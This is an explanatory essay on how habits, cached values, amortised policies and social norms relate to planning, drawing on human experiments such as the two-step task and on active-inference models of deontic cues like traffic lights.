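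When people had no time limit, practice seemed to have left no habit. They needed an average of 44 trials to master the new arrangement after four days of practice, and 40 after minimal practice with a different set of symbols. Then they had to respond exactly on the last of four tones, with the symbol appearing 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone.

People who had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds during which accurate responses were possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common than after minimal practice, and in the next 300 they were 7 points more common.

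Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The symbol causes the brain to prepare the old response after a time T₁ and the new one after a usually longer time T₂, which replaces the old response when it arrives. People make whichever response is ready when they have to move. The chance that the old response is ready and the new one is not is

> p(T₁ < t) × p(T₂ > t)

where t is the time allowed. Suppose T₁ averages 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, and T₂ averages 550 with a standard deviation of 100. The last column of the table shows what happens if further practice makes the old response ready 50 milliseconds sooner.

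| Time allowed | Chance that only the old response is ready | The same, after further practice |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 400 ms | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 600 ms | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 800 ms | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Practice can therefore make habitual errors more common without making the habit harder to override. A second experiment fits this account. In it, 14 people completed 20,000 trials over 20 days. They made more habitual errors than the four-day group when they had little time, but not when they had more time. The model predicted this increase from their faster preparation alone.

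The race may also explain why de Wit and colleagues found no habits. Their participants had to withhold a response, and people can prepare an unwanted response without making it. In Hardwick's task, people had to respond at a set time, so they could not wait until the better response was ready.

Brain recordings add evidence that people prepare habits they never carry out. *Neural dynamics of covert habit activation and control in humans*, a preprint from November 2025, describes a 14-day study using scalp electrodes. The researchers found a signal that people were preparing the hand for the habitual response, even on trials where they then responded correctly. A frontal brain rhythm associated with control was also stronger when people overcame stronger habits.

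People in these experiments learned arbitrary pairs of signals and keys, whereas a rat can press its lever at any time. Hardwick and colleagues leave open how closely the two kinds of habit are related, but their result shows that a devaluation test without time pressure can miss a stored response in people.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives the experimenter only one change to study, whereas the *two-step task* from *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) provides evidence on every trial. A person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A usually leads to, say, a red screen and B to a blue one. These common transitions happen 70% of the time, and in the other 30% a rare transition leads to the opposite screen. Each screen offers two more options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly during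 the experiment.

Suppose a person chooses A, a rare transition leads to blue, and the option chosen there pays. Before this trial, the person valued both screens and both symbols at 0.5, and the reward raises a value to 0.6. A model-free learner credits the symbol that came before the reward. A is now worth 0.6 and B still 0.5, so the learner tends to choose A again. A planner credits the blue screen and works out the symbols from the transitions:

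> value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
>
> value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner tends to switch to B, which is the better way to reach blue. The four possible trials give these predictions:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats the symbol | Repeats the symbol |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats the symbol | Switches |
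| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the symbol |

As a group, the 17 participants, who each completed 201 trials, showed both patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat a symbol, but the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two strategies, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for planning. The mixture varied between people, and only seven of the 17 clearly showed both effects individually.

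Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with errors in model-free predictions. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that this activity also reflected the planner's predictions, and more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. They took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

Many later studies have found this mixture of habit and planning. One from October 2025, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, found an average weight on planning of 0.63. This weight did not vary significantly with the severity of participants' alcohol problems.

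### Planners with the wrong map

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, object that people whose choices look like a mixture of habit and planning may only be planning with a mistaken model of the task.

Suppose a person believes that each symbol will lead wherever it led last time, and that the other symbol leads to the other screen. If A leads to blue by a rare transition and a reward follows, this person expects A to lead to blue again, values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and so repeats A. If no reward follows the rare transition, the person switches to B. A model-free learner would make the same choices, but this person makes them using a world model. If the person holds this belief on some trials and the correct one on others, the standard analysis will show a mixture of model-free and model-based choice.

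To reduce such misunderstandings, Feher da Silva and Hare put the task into a story that explained the rare transitions. Their earlier conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes a magic-carpet version, played by 21 people, and a spaceship version, played by 24. With the more detailed instructions, people mostly planned their choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. The researchers also found that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action* (2020), likewise attribute planning in such tasks mainly to people's knowledge of how the task works.

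The task can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare show that after small changes to the design, a purely model-free agent can produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

The original task also gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance. If the best option is rewarded 60% of the time on one screen and 50% on the other, the better symbol yields 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 rewards per trial and the worse one 0.53. Choosing the better symbol on all 201 trials would earn only about eight more rewards than always choosing the worse one. A person who planned little in this task might plan more if planning earned more rewards.

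The better-instructed participants clearly used the structure of the task, but we cannot tell from their choices when they did so. A person could raise the stored value of B immediately after the rare transition to blue, then look it up on the next trial. That would be model-based learning followed by an amortised choice, as when the cyclist works out her turns on Sunday and memorises them. There is some evidence that people do part of this work while learning or resting.

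Momennejad and colleagues (2017) studied the *successor representation*, a method that stores only part of the answer. An agent using it stores which situations tend to follow each action, and multiplies these predictions by the current rewards when it has to choose. The cyclist might store the fact that going left usually takes her over the bridge and along the market street. If she hears that roadworks add five minutes on the market street, she can immediately add them to the time for going left. But if the bridge closes, her stored predictions still include crossing it. People in two experiments likewise adapted more easily to changes in rewards than to changes in which situations followed which. An agent using a successor representation would pass an outcome devaluation test without searching through possible futures.

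### Practice can deepen planning

In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that people looked further ahead as they became more expert at a board game in which a player wins by getting four pieces in a row. They fitted the players' moves with a model that searches ahead, and the depth of search that best explained the moves increased with expertise. This suggests that practice does not simply replace planning with stored responses, since that would make experts look ahead less than beginners.

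This does not mean that experts store less. A player who has learned to recognise good positions can discard poor moves sooner and use the saved effort to follow the remaining lines further. AlphaGo Zero's learned network helps its search in the same way. Unlike a lever or a row of keys, a game keeps producing new positions, so no fixed set of responses covers them.

Stored results can also affect how people reason. Dasgupta and colleagues found that people reuse earlier inferences when they answer related questions, so how they worked out one probability affects the next one they give. This saves effort, but an error in the first answer can carry over into the second. This reuse is amortised inference in the original Bayesian sense and involves no habitual action.

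### Does a habit store values or repetitions?

Many computational models treat a habit as a set of cached values learned from reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose that a habit stores only how often, and how recently, the agent has taken each action. In a simple form, the two learning rules are

> cached value: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η × (reward − Q(x, a))
>
> habit strength: H(x, a) ← H(x, a) + η × (1 if the agent took action a, otherwise 0, − H(x, a))

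where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Reward appears only in the first rule. In the second, a rewarding action becomes a habit because a separate goal-directed process keeps choosing it.

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, from 2025, traces two rules that are older than reinforcement learning to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect is that people and animals repeat actions that led to reward, and his law of exercise is that they repeat past actions regardless of reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that early psychologists such as William James, and some recent ones, understood habits as repetition regardless of reward, which makes it doubtful that habit is the same thing as model-free learning.

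Outcome devaluation cannot distinguish between the two rules. After a rat has earned a pellet with each of several hundred presses, its Q and H for pressing are both high. Neither changes while the experimenter makes the pellets unpleasant, because the rat is not pressing. Both rules therefore predict that the rat will go on pressing when it returns to the lever.

The cached-value and habit-strength accounts predict different results in a long test without food. With a learning rate η of 0.1, ten unrewarded presses reduce a cached value from 1 to 0.35, while habit strength stays at 1. But goal-directed control may also reduce pressing once the rat learns that the food has stopped, so a gradual decline does not prove that the habit stored a value.

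More informative experiments vary how often people take an action while holding its reward constant. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that people were more likely to choose what they had chosen often before, whatever its reward. This effect was smaller than the effect of reward, and weaker on response times than on choices. The 2025 study that modelled sequential decisions also found a bias towards repetition.

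In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, the 2026 study from the previous section, people had 600 milliseconds to press the key for each target on a screen. The targets often followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which most people did not consciously notice. Occasionally two targets appeared, one paying 80% of the time and the other 20%, and sometimes the sequence favoured the worse one. In the models that explained these choices best, the strength of the habit was

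> times this action followed the last two actions / times any action followed the last two actions

If someone had made the same two presses 50 times and followed them with the third key 40 times, the habit strength for that key would be 0.8. The formula doesn't include whether any of these presses earned a point.

The two-step data contain similar evidence. Daw and colleagues found that, besides responding to reward and transition, people tended to choose the same symbol again regardless of either. An account based on cached values has to add this tendency separately, whereas *Habits without values* explains it as the habit itself. Its model also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation, the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form, and the persistence of an action after food starts arriving whether or not the animal performs it.

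How recently someone made a response may influence their next choice more than how often they have made it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, describes a colour-sorting experiment by Giesen and colleagues in which the most recent response predicted the next one better than the number of past repetitions did. The editorial adds that recency probably cannot explain the results of standard habit experiments, which usually keep recency equal while varying the amount of practice.

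Together, these results are good evidence that repetition affects choice by itself. They do not rule out cached values, because both could influence a person's choices, and reward had a larger effect than repetition where researchers compared the two.

### Is a habit an amortised policy?

On either account a habit is a stored policy, since it gives an action without a search. Whether amortised optimisation produced it depends on how the agent acquired it. Cached values qualify because the agent learns them from reward. A count of past actions qualifies only indirectly, when a planner chose those actions. Counting them then copies the planner's answers, much as behavioural cloning does. The count does not qualify if the agent took the actions by accident or under instruction, because nobody optimised them.

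Habits and cached values also respond differently to mistakes. Suppose a habit controls every choice, and the agent takes an action with a probability equal to the habit's strength, H. The average change in H is then η × (H − H), or zero. The habit may drift by chance, but nothing pushes it towards better actions, however bad the results. Poor rewards would lower a cached value.

A habit based on repetition therefore needs another process to correct it. If η is 0.1 and a planner makes 20% of the choices, always avoiding the bad action, the habit loses an average of 2% of its strength per choice and halves after about 34 choices. The correction is slower under time pressure because the planner has less chance to act.

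The result of a devaluation test depends on what the stored policy takes as input. A rat could learn over many days to press when hungry and not when full. Its policy would then include hunger in the situation x, and after a large meal it would stop pressing without planning. By the psychologists' definition this would not be a habit, although the rat had stored the whole policy in advance. Failing the test can therefore reveal a stored response that ignores the present value of its outcome, but an agent can pass using either a stored policy or a plan.

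## Can norm-following be modelled as action without planning?

A cyclist's habits come from her own past rides, but people also follow rules that others established. A *norm* is a shared expectation about what people should do in a given kind of situation. Someone who stops at a red light on an empty street at 4 am gains nothing by waiting and would risk almost nothing by crossing. *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019) proposes that in such cases the light prompts the action directly. The paper calls the light a *deontic cue*, a sign that a social rule applies. The support it gives to stopping is the *deontic value* of that action.

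In active inference, a plan's expected free energy covers what the agent would learn and whether it would get the outcomes it prefers. The proposal adds deontic value, which covers what a typical member of the agent's community would do. A pedestrian could work this out by reasoning about what other people expect, what they think he expects, and so on. That would take time and effort, yet people usually do the expected thing at once, even when they are alone. Constant and colleagues argue that people can do this because they rely on their surroundings to know what others would do.

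### Adding a norm to a plan

The 2019 formula combines the cue with the planning score:

> log support for an action = log p(cue | action) − G(action)

G is the expected free energy, so lower is better, and exponentials again turn support into probabilities.

Suppose stopping has a score of 2 and crossing has a score of 1. Based on planning alone, the pedestrian stops with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−1)), or 0.27. Now suppose he has learned that 90% of the people who stop at such places are facing a red light, compared with 10% of those who cross. The weight for stopping becomes 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122 and the weight for crossing becomes 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. He now stops with probability 0.77.

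The cue probability is the probability of the light given the action, which may seem backwards. In *Representation Wars* (Constant, Clark and Friston, 2021), the agent's model treats a stop sign as likely to be in view when the agent is stopping. When the agent sees a stop sign, it therefore infers that it is stopping, and it stops. Planning as inference is similar, except that the agent infers its action from an imagined good outcome instead of from something it can already see.

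The probabilities depend on local behaviour. If 60% of those who cross do so on red, the same calculation gives only a 0.36 probability of stopping. The 2021 paper suggests that pedestrians can trust the light as a guide to other people's behaviour in Canada, but perhaps not in France.

The arithmetic is the same as for a habit used as a prior, except that deontic value changes with the cue the agent sees. If the light is green and the cue probabilities are 0.1 for stopping and 0.9 for crossing, the pedestrian stops with probability 0.04.

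### How the surroundings come to hold the answer

Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020), in *A World Unto Itself*, give the example of a path across a park. Someone who takes the same route over the grass every day wears it down. The bare earth then becomes a cue that guides the walker and everyone else, so nobody has to work out the route again.

Constant and colleagues' 2019 paper describes the environment as "learning" in this process, and represents the learning with counts. Each place has a count for every cue that it can present, and the probability of finding a cue there is

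> count for that cue / total of all counts at that place

Actions at that place add to the counts. Suppose part of the lawn has counts of 9 for bare earth and 1 for grass, so a walker finds a path there with probability 0.9. If the next ten events all add to the grass count, that probability falls to 9/20, or 0.45. If the counts had been 900 and 100, the same ten events would have lowered it only to 900/1,010, or 0.89. A cue that many people have used can therefore persist despite exceptions. It is also easier to learn, because it looks much the same each time.

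A traffic light fits this model less well than a path does, because pedestrians do not make the light turn red more often by stopping. In the 2019 paper, a deontic cue must resist interference, since a light that people could turn green whenever they liked would have little influence on them. Repeated behaviour instead maintains the link between red and stopping. If everyone began to cross on red, the light would lose its deontic value even though its timing had not changed.

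The solution is therefore stored partly in the surroundings, which supply the cue at the right place and time, and partly in each person, who has learned which action goes with it. A traffic light would not guide a visitor who had never seen one, and someone who knows the rule still needs the light to know when to stop. Constant and colleagues call the external part a "cache" that all members of the community share.

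Sharing can make a stored policy worthwhile for people who make too few choices to justify learning it by themselves. With the figures from the first section, someone who will make only 100 choices should plan, which takes 1,000 units of computation, because learning a policy alone would take 10,000. But suppose one person works out the policy and marks it with cues that anyone else can learn using 50 units. If 100 people then make 100 choices each, the total is 16,000 units: 10,000 to work out the policy, 5,000 to learn the cues and 1,000 to apply the policy. If they all planned, they would use 100,000.

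Some of this planning is deliberate. The 2021 paper mentions cities that synchronise their traffic lights with the flow of traffic at different hours. Engineers solve the problem in advance, so drivers only need to respond to the lights.

### Does the norm add to planning or replace it?

The formula contains G, so the agent has to score both actions before it can use the formula. The norm changes the result of planning but saves no computation.

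Constant and colleagues (2021) write that deontic action "circumnavigates" the computation of expected free energy, so the cue triggers the action without any planning. But they also write that deontic value "supplements or supplants" the part of the model that links hidden states to observations, and that the two pathways can operate side by side and inform each other. Their wording allows the norm either to add to planning or to replace it.

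These two possibilities predict different behaviour when the stakes change. The table gives the probability of stopping at a red light, with cue probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as before.

| Situation | Planning alone | Norm added to planning | Norm instead of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain either way (equal scores) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Crossing saves a little time (scores of 2 and 1) | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
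| Someone has collapsed across the road (scores of 5 and 1) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Only the agent in the last column is amortised, because it looks up an action without searching or scoring plans. It keeps waiting when waiting has become a bad idea, just as a rat with a habit keeps doing the same thing after devaluation. The agent in the middle column plans, with a bias towards what other people do.

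Vasil and colleagues offer a way to connect the two, in which the agent combines expected free energy with deontic value. They say a high enough deontic value will dominate the choice and appear as a habit. If the cue probabilities are 0.9999 for stopping and 0.0001 for crossing, for example, the expected free energy of crossing must be at least 9.2 lower than that of stopping before the agent is more likely to cross than stop. In ordinary circumstances, this agent would be hard to tell apart from one that never plans.

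However, the agent still computes both scores and then ignores them. To save that work, it would have to know in advance that planning could not change its choice. If scores at a road crossing never differ by more than 5, an agent with such a strong cue can safely skip the comparison. Such a rule would be a form of arbitration, but the formula doesn't include one.

### Knowing when the rule applies

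The philosopher Jakob Hohwy objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that an agent must work out whether a quick response is appropriate to its situation before relying on it. For example, a driver should stop at a red light, but not if a police officer is waving the traffic through. If the agent needs a detailed model of its situation to judge this, it still needs that model even when it relies on quick responses.

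Constant and colleagues reply that the agent learns how much confidence to place in each cue. This confidence is called *precision*, and it measures how reliable the link between a cue and an action is. One simple way to represent it is to raise the cue probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 1, which represents full confidence, a red light favours stopping by 9 to 1. At a power of 0.5 it favours stopping by 3 to 1, and the pedestrian in the first example stops with probability 0.52 instead of 0.77. At a power of 0, the cue has no influence and the probability returns to 0.27, so an agent that distrusts the cue falls back on planning.

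According to the reply, these changes need no supervisor within the agent. A table-tennis player returns shots fluently as long as the ball does roughly what she expects. Low-level processes correct small errors in her predictions, but a large surprise passes to higher levels and shifts her confidence towards other sources of information. The surroundings can also indicate how much confidence a situation deserves. Drivers who see warning triangles around a broken-down car, for instance, learn that the usual rules of the lane may not hold.

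The 2021 paper also describes how an agent might move from planning to a deontic response. A parent at the beach sees a child run towards the sea and, unsure whether the child is in danger, plans what to do and runs after her. After many visits, the parent takes the child's arm when they reach the sand, without planning.

The reply works best for situations the agent has met before. A driver who has often seen police officers direct traffic can store a separate response for that case. But a situation can be unusual without surprising the agent when it chooses. If a light has been stuck on red for an hour, a driver who has just arrived sees an ordinary red light. He can discover the problem only by waiting, and only if he has some idea how long a red light normally lasts.

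Hohwy's objection also counts more against the claim that norm-following needs no model of the situation than against the claim that it can be amortised. An agent can work out what kind of situation it is in without planning. A norm could work like a context-dependent habit, in which the agent infers its context and then uses the stored response for it. But the agent would then hold a belief about its situation, and according to the 2021 paper, deontic action involves no such belief.

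### Action without representation

That claim is the paper's main contribution to a long dispute in the philosophy of mind. *Representationalists* think the brain works by manipulating internal stand-ins for things in the world. *Dynamicists* think much behaviour comes from a direct coupling between brain, body and environment. Constant and colleagues argue that active inference can accommodate both views, because planning uses representations and deontic action does not.

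They count a process as representational if it is about something other than itself and can be right or wrong about that thing. Planning qualifies because the agent forms beliefs about hidden states and predicts what would follow from each action. They argue that deontic action links an observation directly to an action, without a belief about what caused the observation. It can succeed or fail only in the sense that the person and their surroundings work together well or badly. They compare it to a reflex that the agent has learned from its culture, and add that one such reflex can set off another. For example, stopping at a red light may prompt someone to check their phone for messages.

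This argument has a gap because the paper presents the two conditions only as *sufficient* for representation. A process that fails them could still be representational unless the conditions are also necessary, and many philosophers who disagree about representation disagree about whether they are.

The paper's own account of perception raises another difficulty. On that account, a sensation of red could come from a jacket, a car or a traffic light, so the brain has to infer the cause. A pedestrian who stops for traffic lights but not for red jackets must already have made that inference. The direct link from cue to action can begin only after he has recognised the cue, and recognition clearly counts as representation by the paper's standards.

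Constant, Clark and Friston concede that people need representations to acquire a deontic response, but claim that, after enough learning, representations sometimes no longer play a role in producing the action. This is plausible for the comparison of future outcomes, which a stored policy makes unnecessary. But the claim holds only if the norm replaces planning. If the agent instead adds the norm to G, every choice still involves beliefs about hidden states and predicted consequences.

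### What evidence the papers offer

The 2019 paper describes its model as "purely theoretical" and contains no simulation. As future work, it proposes simulating groups of agents with different preferences and comparing the results with people's behaviour in virtual environments. The 2021 paper also reports no new data, and it leaves open which brain mechanism would carry out deontic action.

The 2019 paper reinterprets earlier experiments on conformity. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch found that people sometimes go along with a group's wrong answer to a simple visual question. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard then showed that a wish for approval explains only part of this, since people also treat others' judgements as evidence. In a 2012 study, people comparing objects sided with the majority only when they were unsure of their own ability and enough others had given the same answer. Constant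 and colleagues suggest that a larger group acts like a larger count, which makes the cue more reliable.

These results are compatible with the model but don't test it, because any theory in which people learn from others predicts more conformity when majorities are large or observers are uncertain. A better test would resemble outcome devaluation. Experimenters could train people to follow a cue that shows what others do, then make the cue less worthwhile to follow and see whether people adjust at once. They could also limit response time, since people in the key-pressing experiments gave old responses mainly when they had to act quickly.

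### Later uses of deontic value

Vasil and colleagues applied the idea to language, which they regard as perhaps the best-known system of deontic cues. Someone who knows the English construction "let alone" can expect "let alone four" after hearing "I could barely run one mile". Speakers maintain such patterns by using them, much as walkers maintain a path, so each speaker has a ready-made way to phrase something.

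Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, use deontic value in a theory of power. They argue that people can influence what others do by controlling social scripts, such as the sequence of being seated, ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. Their formula adds the log probability of the cue to the negative of expected free energy, as in the 2019 paper, and they say that norms "modulate" the choice of plan. They use "deontic value" to mean the resulting probability of the plan, whereas the 2021 paper uses it to mean only the cue's contribution.

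In *Normative active inference* (November 2025), Constant, Albarracin and Friston simulated a self-driving car that has to decide whether to change lanes. A full centre line means the car should stay in its lane, and a dashed line means it may cross. A siren means an emergency vehicle needs to pass, so the car should move over even if the line is full. Other drivers honk if the car crosses a full line, and it strongly prefers to avoid being honked at. The researchers ran seven conditions of ten decisions each.

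| Centre line | Siren | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Moved up to the decision point and kept its lane |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, although other drivers honked |
| Dashed | No | Crossed, with low confidence |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed quickly, before the line changed |
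| Full, then dashed | Started partway through | Waited slightly longer, then crossed |

The cues affect the car's actions only indirectly, by changing its beliefs about which legal context it is in. Those beliefs change its preferences, and the car then scores its plans by expected free energy. The car initially assigns a probability of 0.125 to an emergency. A siren sounds with probability 0.875 in an emergency and 0.125 otherwise, so by Bayes' rule one siren raises the probability of an emergency to 0.5. A second siren raises it to 0.875 if the emergency continues. An emergency greatly strengthens the car's preference for reaching the other lane, which then outweighs its preference against honking.

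This model accommodates Hohwy's objection, since the car works out its context before it decides what to do. It also places the norm entirely inside planning. Constant and colleagues start from the economic argument that people follow rules when deliberating would use more resources, but their car deliberates at every step. So "deontic cue", which meant a shortcut past planning in the 2021 paper, no longer has that meaning here, although Constant and Friston co-wrote both papers.

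The simulation shows that context-dependent preferences can resolve a conflict between two rules, but it is not evidence that people resolve such conflicts this way, because the researchers chose the preferences and probabilities to produce sensible behaviour in a single scenario. The car does not learn, though the researchers suggest that a later version could learn its parameters from how often people do things. A simulated pedestrian might then learn to ignore red lights on empty streets in France but obey them in Germany.

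### Is amortised optimisation the same as deontic action?

The comment under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* pairs amortised optimisation with deontic action. This is right when a norm replaces planning, because the person then acts from a stored policy. But some amortised behaviour isn't norm-following. The cyclist learned her memorised turns alone, and no social rule requires them. Agents can also follow norms by planning. A driver may stop at a red light because he has considered the fine, and the simulated car moves over after comparing its options.

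Whether a norm was ever optimised also depends on whom people learned it from. When people copy a community of careful planners, they inherit the results of that planning, as a network does when it learns from a planner's answers. But a cue's deontic value depends only on how often people act in a certain way when they see it. A path across a lawn may follow the route of the first few walkers, who may have chosen it badly. Later walkers will strengthen it anyway, acting from a stored policy that no process ever tested against the alternatives.

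Storing a policy outside the agent also affects who can change it. The cyclist can correct an outdated habit through her own experience. One person who stops using a path does little to remove it, but a city can change the behaviour of thousands of drivers overnight by reprogramming a traffic light. A trained network usually has its policy in its own weights, so changing its surroundings changes only its inputs. Traffic lights are also inputs to the driver, but other people arranged them to guide him.

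The comment adds that the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation roughly corresponds to that between representationalism and dynamicism. Amortised inference in its original sense is a counterexample, because a recognition network produces a belief about the hidden cause of an observation in a single pass.

Finally, the formula has no term for obligation. Suppose 90% of people with open umbrellas are standing in the rain, compared with 10% of people without them. Rain then supports opening an umbrella exactly as strongly as a red light supports stopping, although people have no obligation to others to stay dry. The 2019 paper excludes such cases only in its definition of deontic cues as signs of an obligatory rule. The 2025 simulation comes closer to representing obligation, because other drivers honk in disapproval when the car breaks a rule. But the car responds to this disapproval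 by predicting the honking and weighing it against its other preferences, which is planning.

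## What other accounts are there of how people follow norms?

According to the theory of deontic value, a pedestrian who waits at a red light on an empty street may have stored the act of waiting. In four other accounts of norm-following, she may instead have stored a dislike of crossing, a sense of how people like her behave, a decision that someone reached long ago, or a rule that she plans around. The accounts also differ over how much she still has to work out at the kerb.

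| Account | What she has stored | What she works out at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Learned action values | how good or bad crossing on red is | which action has the highest value |
| Appropriateness | how people like her behave in places like this | what kind of situation this is |
| Rules as past decisions | an answer that she or others reached earlier | whether the rule applies, and perhaps whether to reopen it |
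| Rules as constraints | the rule itself | the best plan that the rule allows |

### A value attached to the act

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) explains much of moral judgement by the difference between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner assigns value to an act, such as hitting someone, whereas a model-based learner assigns value to the act's outcome, such as a broken nose.

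Cushman applies this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people accept the first sacrifice and only a small minority accept the second, although a planner who counts lives would accept both, since each saves four on balance. Pushing people has a negative stored value because it has led to tears and punishment since childhood. Flipping switches has no such history, so the stored value conflicts with the planner's choice only in the second version.

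The value belongs to an action in a context, so swinging a hammer can have a negative value when the target is a shin and a positive one when it is a nail. The action can also be mental, such as adopting the goal of harming someone. People judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect, which accounts for about half of the difference between the two trolley cases. Someone who throws a man in front of the trolley has to adopt the goal of putting him in its path, and adopting goals like that has a negative value because it has usually led to bad outcomes.

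Hardly anyone has pushed a person off a bridge, so these values cannot all come from personal experience. Cushman cites evidence that people also learn them by watching others or by being told what happens. Someone could therefore acquire a norm as a ready-made value without being punished. Cushman also predicts that pushing a man with your hands should seem worse than pushing him just as hard with your buttocks, because only the first is a typical way to hurt people. Cushman left this prediction for later research.

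Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, extend this approach from harm to norms in general. They express rival theories in the language of reinforcement learning and ask which variable a norm changes. Suppose crossing on red saves a pedestrian time worth 1, and waiting is worth 0. She might expect a fine of 20 with probability 0.1, expect guilt worth −2, or have a stored value of −1 for crossing. Crossing is worth −1 in all three cases, so she waits.

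The three pedestrians respond differently when circumstances change. If the city announces that it has stopped issuing fines, the first crosses at once and the others still wait. If they learn that the light is broken and that nobody expects them to obey it, the second may cross without guilt. The third has only her stored value, which will not change until she has crossed a few times without anything bad happening. The first two are planners, although we might say the second has "internalised" the norm.

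### Pretending to hurt someone

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tested whether a harmful act is unpleasant even when the person doing it knows it will harm nobody. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group performed five pretend attacks on a research assistant or a doll: they hit a shin with a hammer (a plastic pipe covered the leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun into the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do all this. A third performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

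The experimenter explained each action, stressed that it was pretend, and gave people a minute to think about it. The researchers measured the resistance of people's blood vessels, which rises when the vessels narrow under stress. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
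| Watched pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

If people had been reacting to an imagined injury, watchers should have reacted as strongly as performers, because the injury was the same. The groups already differed in the minute before the first action, when the averages were 90, 31 and 30. However, performers and watchers reported equally negative moods afterwards.

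The reaction seems to fail a devaluation test, since it persisted although the bad outcome had gone, but people's behaviour passed. Only one participant refused all the actions, so whatever controlled the others' choices took into account that nobody would get hurt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people have a stored aversion, but weak evidence that the aversion decides what they do. Physiological data from 33 people were also lost, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors and implausible readings. Embarrassment might account for some of the difference too, since pointing a gun at a stranger's face is more embarrassing than cutting cardboard.

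Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate aversion to an act from concern for its victim. People rated how upset they would feel at stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife (an act without harm) or seeing a footballer break his leg (harm without an act). According to Cushman's 2013 summary, aversion to acts strongly predicted who would condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tests were two years apart, while aversion to outcomes predicted this weakly or not at all.

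Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people learn to dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Someone who has burned her hand on a stove will avoid touching it, but she does not condemn people who touch it. Ayars adds that there is little evidence for the theory's prediction that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements, and that the theory needs unsupported assumptions to explain the role of intentions. The first objection seems the most serious for a theory of norms, because a negative value attached to an action does not by itself imply that other people should avoid it too.

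### What someone like me does here

In *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen contrast two ways of deciding. In the *logic of consequences*, a person asks what she wants and which action will get it. In the *logic of appropriateness*, she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in that situation. A nurse following the logic of appropriateness who discovers she has given the wrong dose reports it because that is what nurses do.

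Following this logic can take a lot of thought. A doctor whose brother turns up as a patient may need time to decide whether she is his doctor or his sister first. March and Olsen accept that people reason about such things, but in their account people compare the present case with roles and precedents instead of comparing possible futures. The doctor works out her answer when she needs it, so she is not simply using a stored policy, but she is not doing direct optimisation either, because she does not search for the action with the best consequences.

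Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suggest that a brain could answer March and Olsen's question by *predictive pattern completion*, a mechanism they borrow from language models. The brain takes a sequence of events and samples a likely continuation, much as a language model samples the next word. When a guest drops a fork in a restaurant, a likely continuation is that the waiter brings a clean one. If the fork is dropped in a kitchen with two brothers present, one of them may just laugh.

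The theory is meant to explain why standards of behaviour depend on context, are often arbitrary, usually work automatically, change over time, and come with approval and disapproval. A continuation only has to be familiar to be likely, so the mechanism can reproduce an arbitrary custom as easily as a useful one. It can also explain *implicit norms*, which people follow and enforce but cannot state precisely, such as how close to stand in conversation. An account in which people store rules in words has difficulty explaining these.

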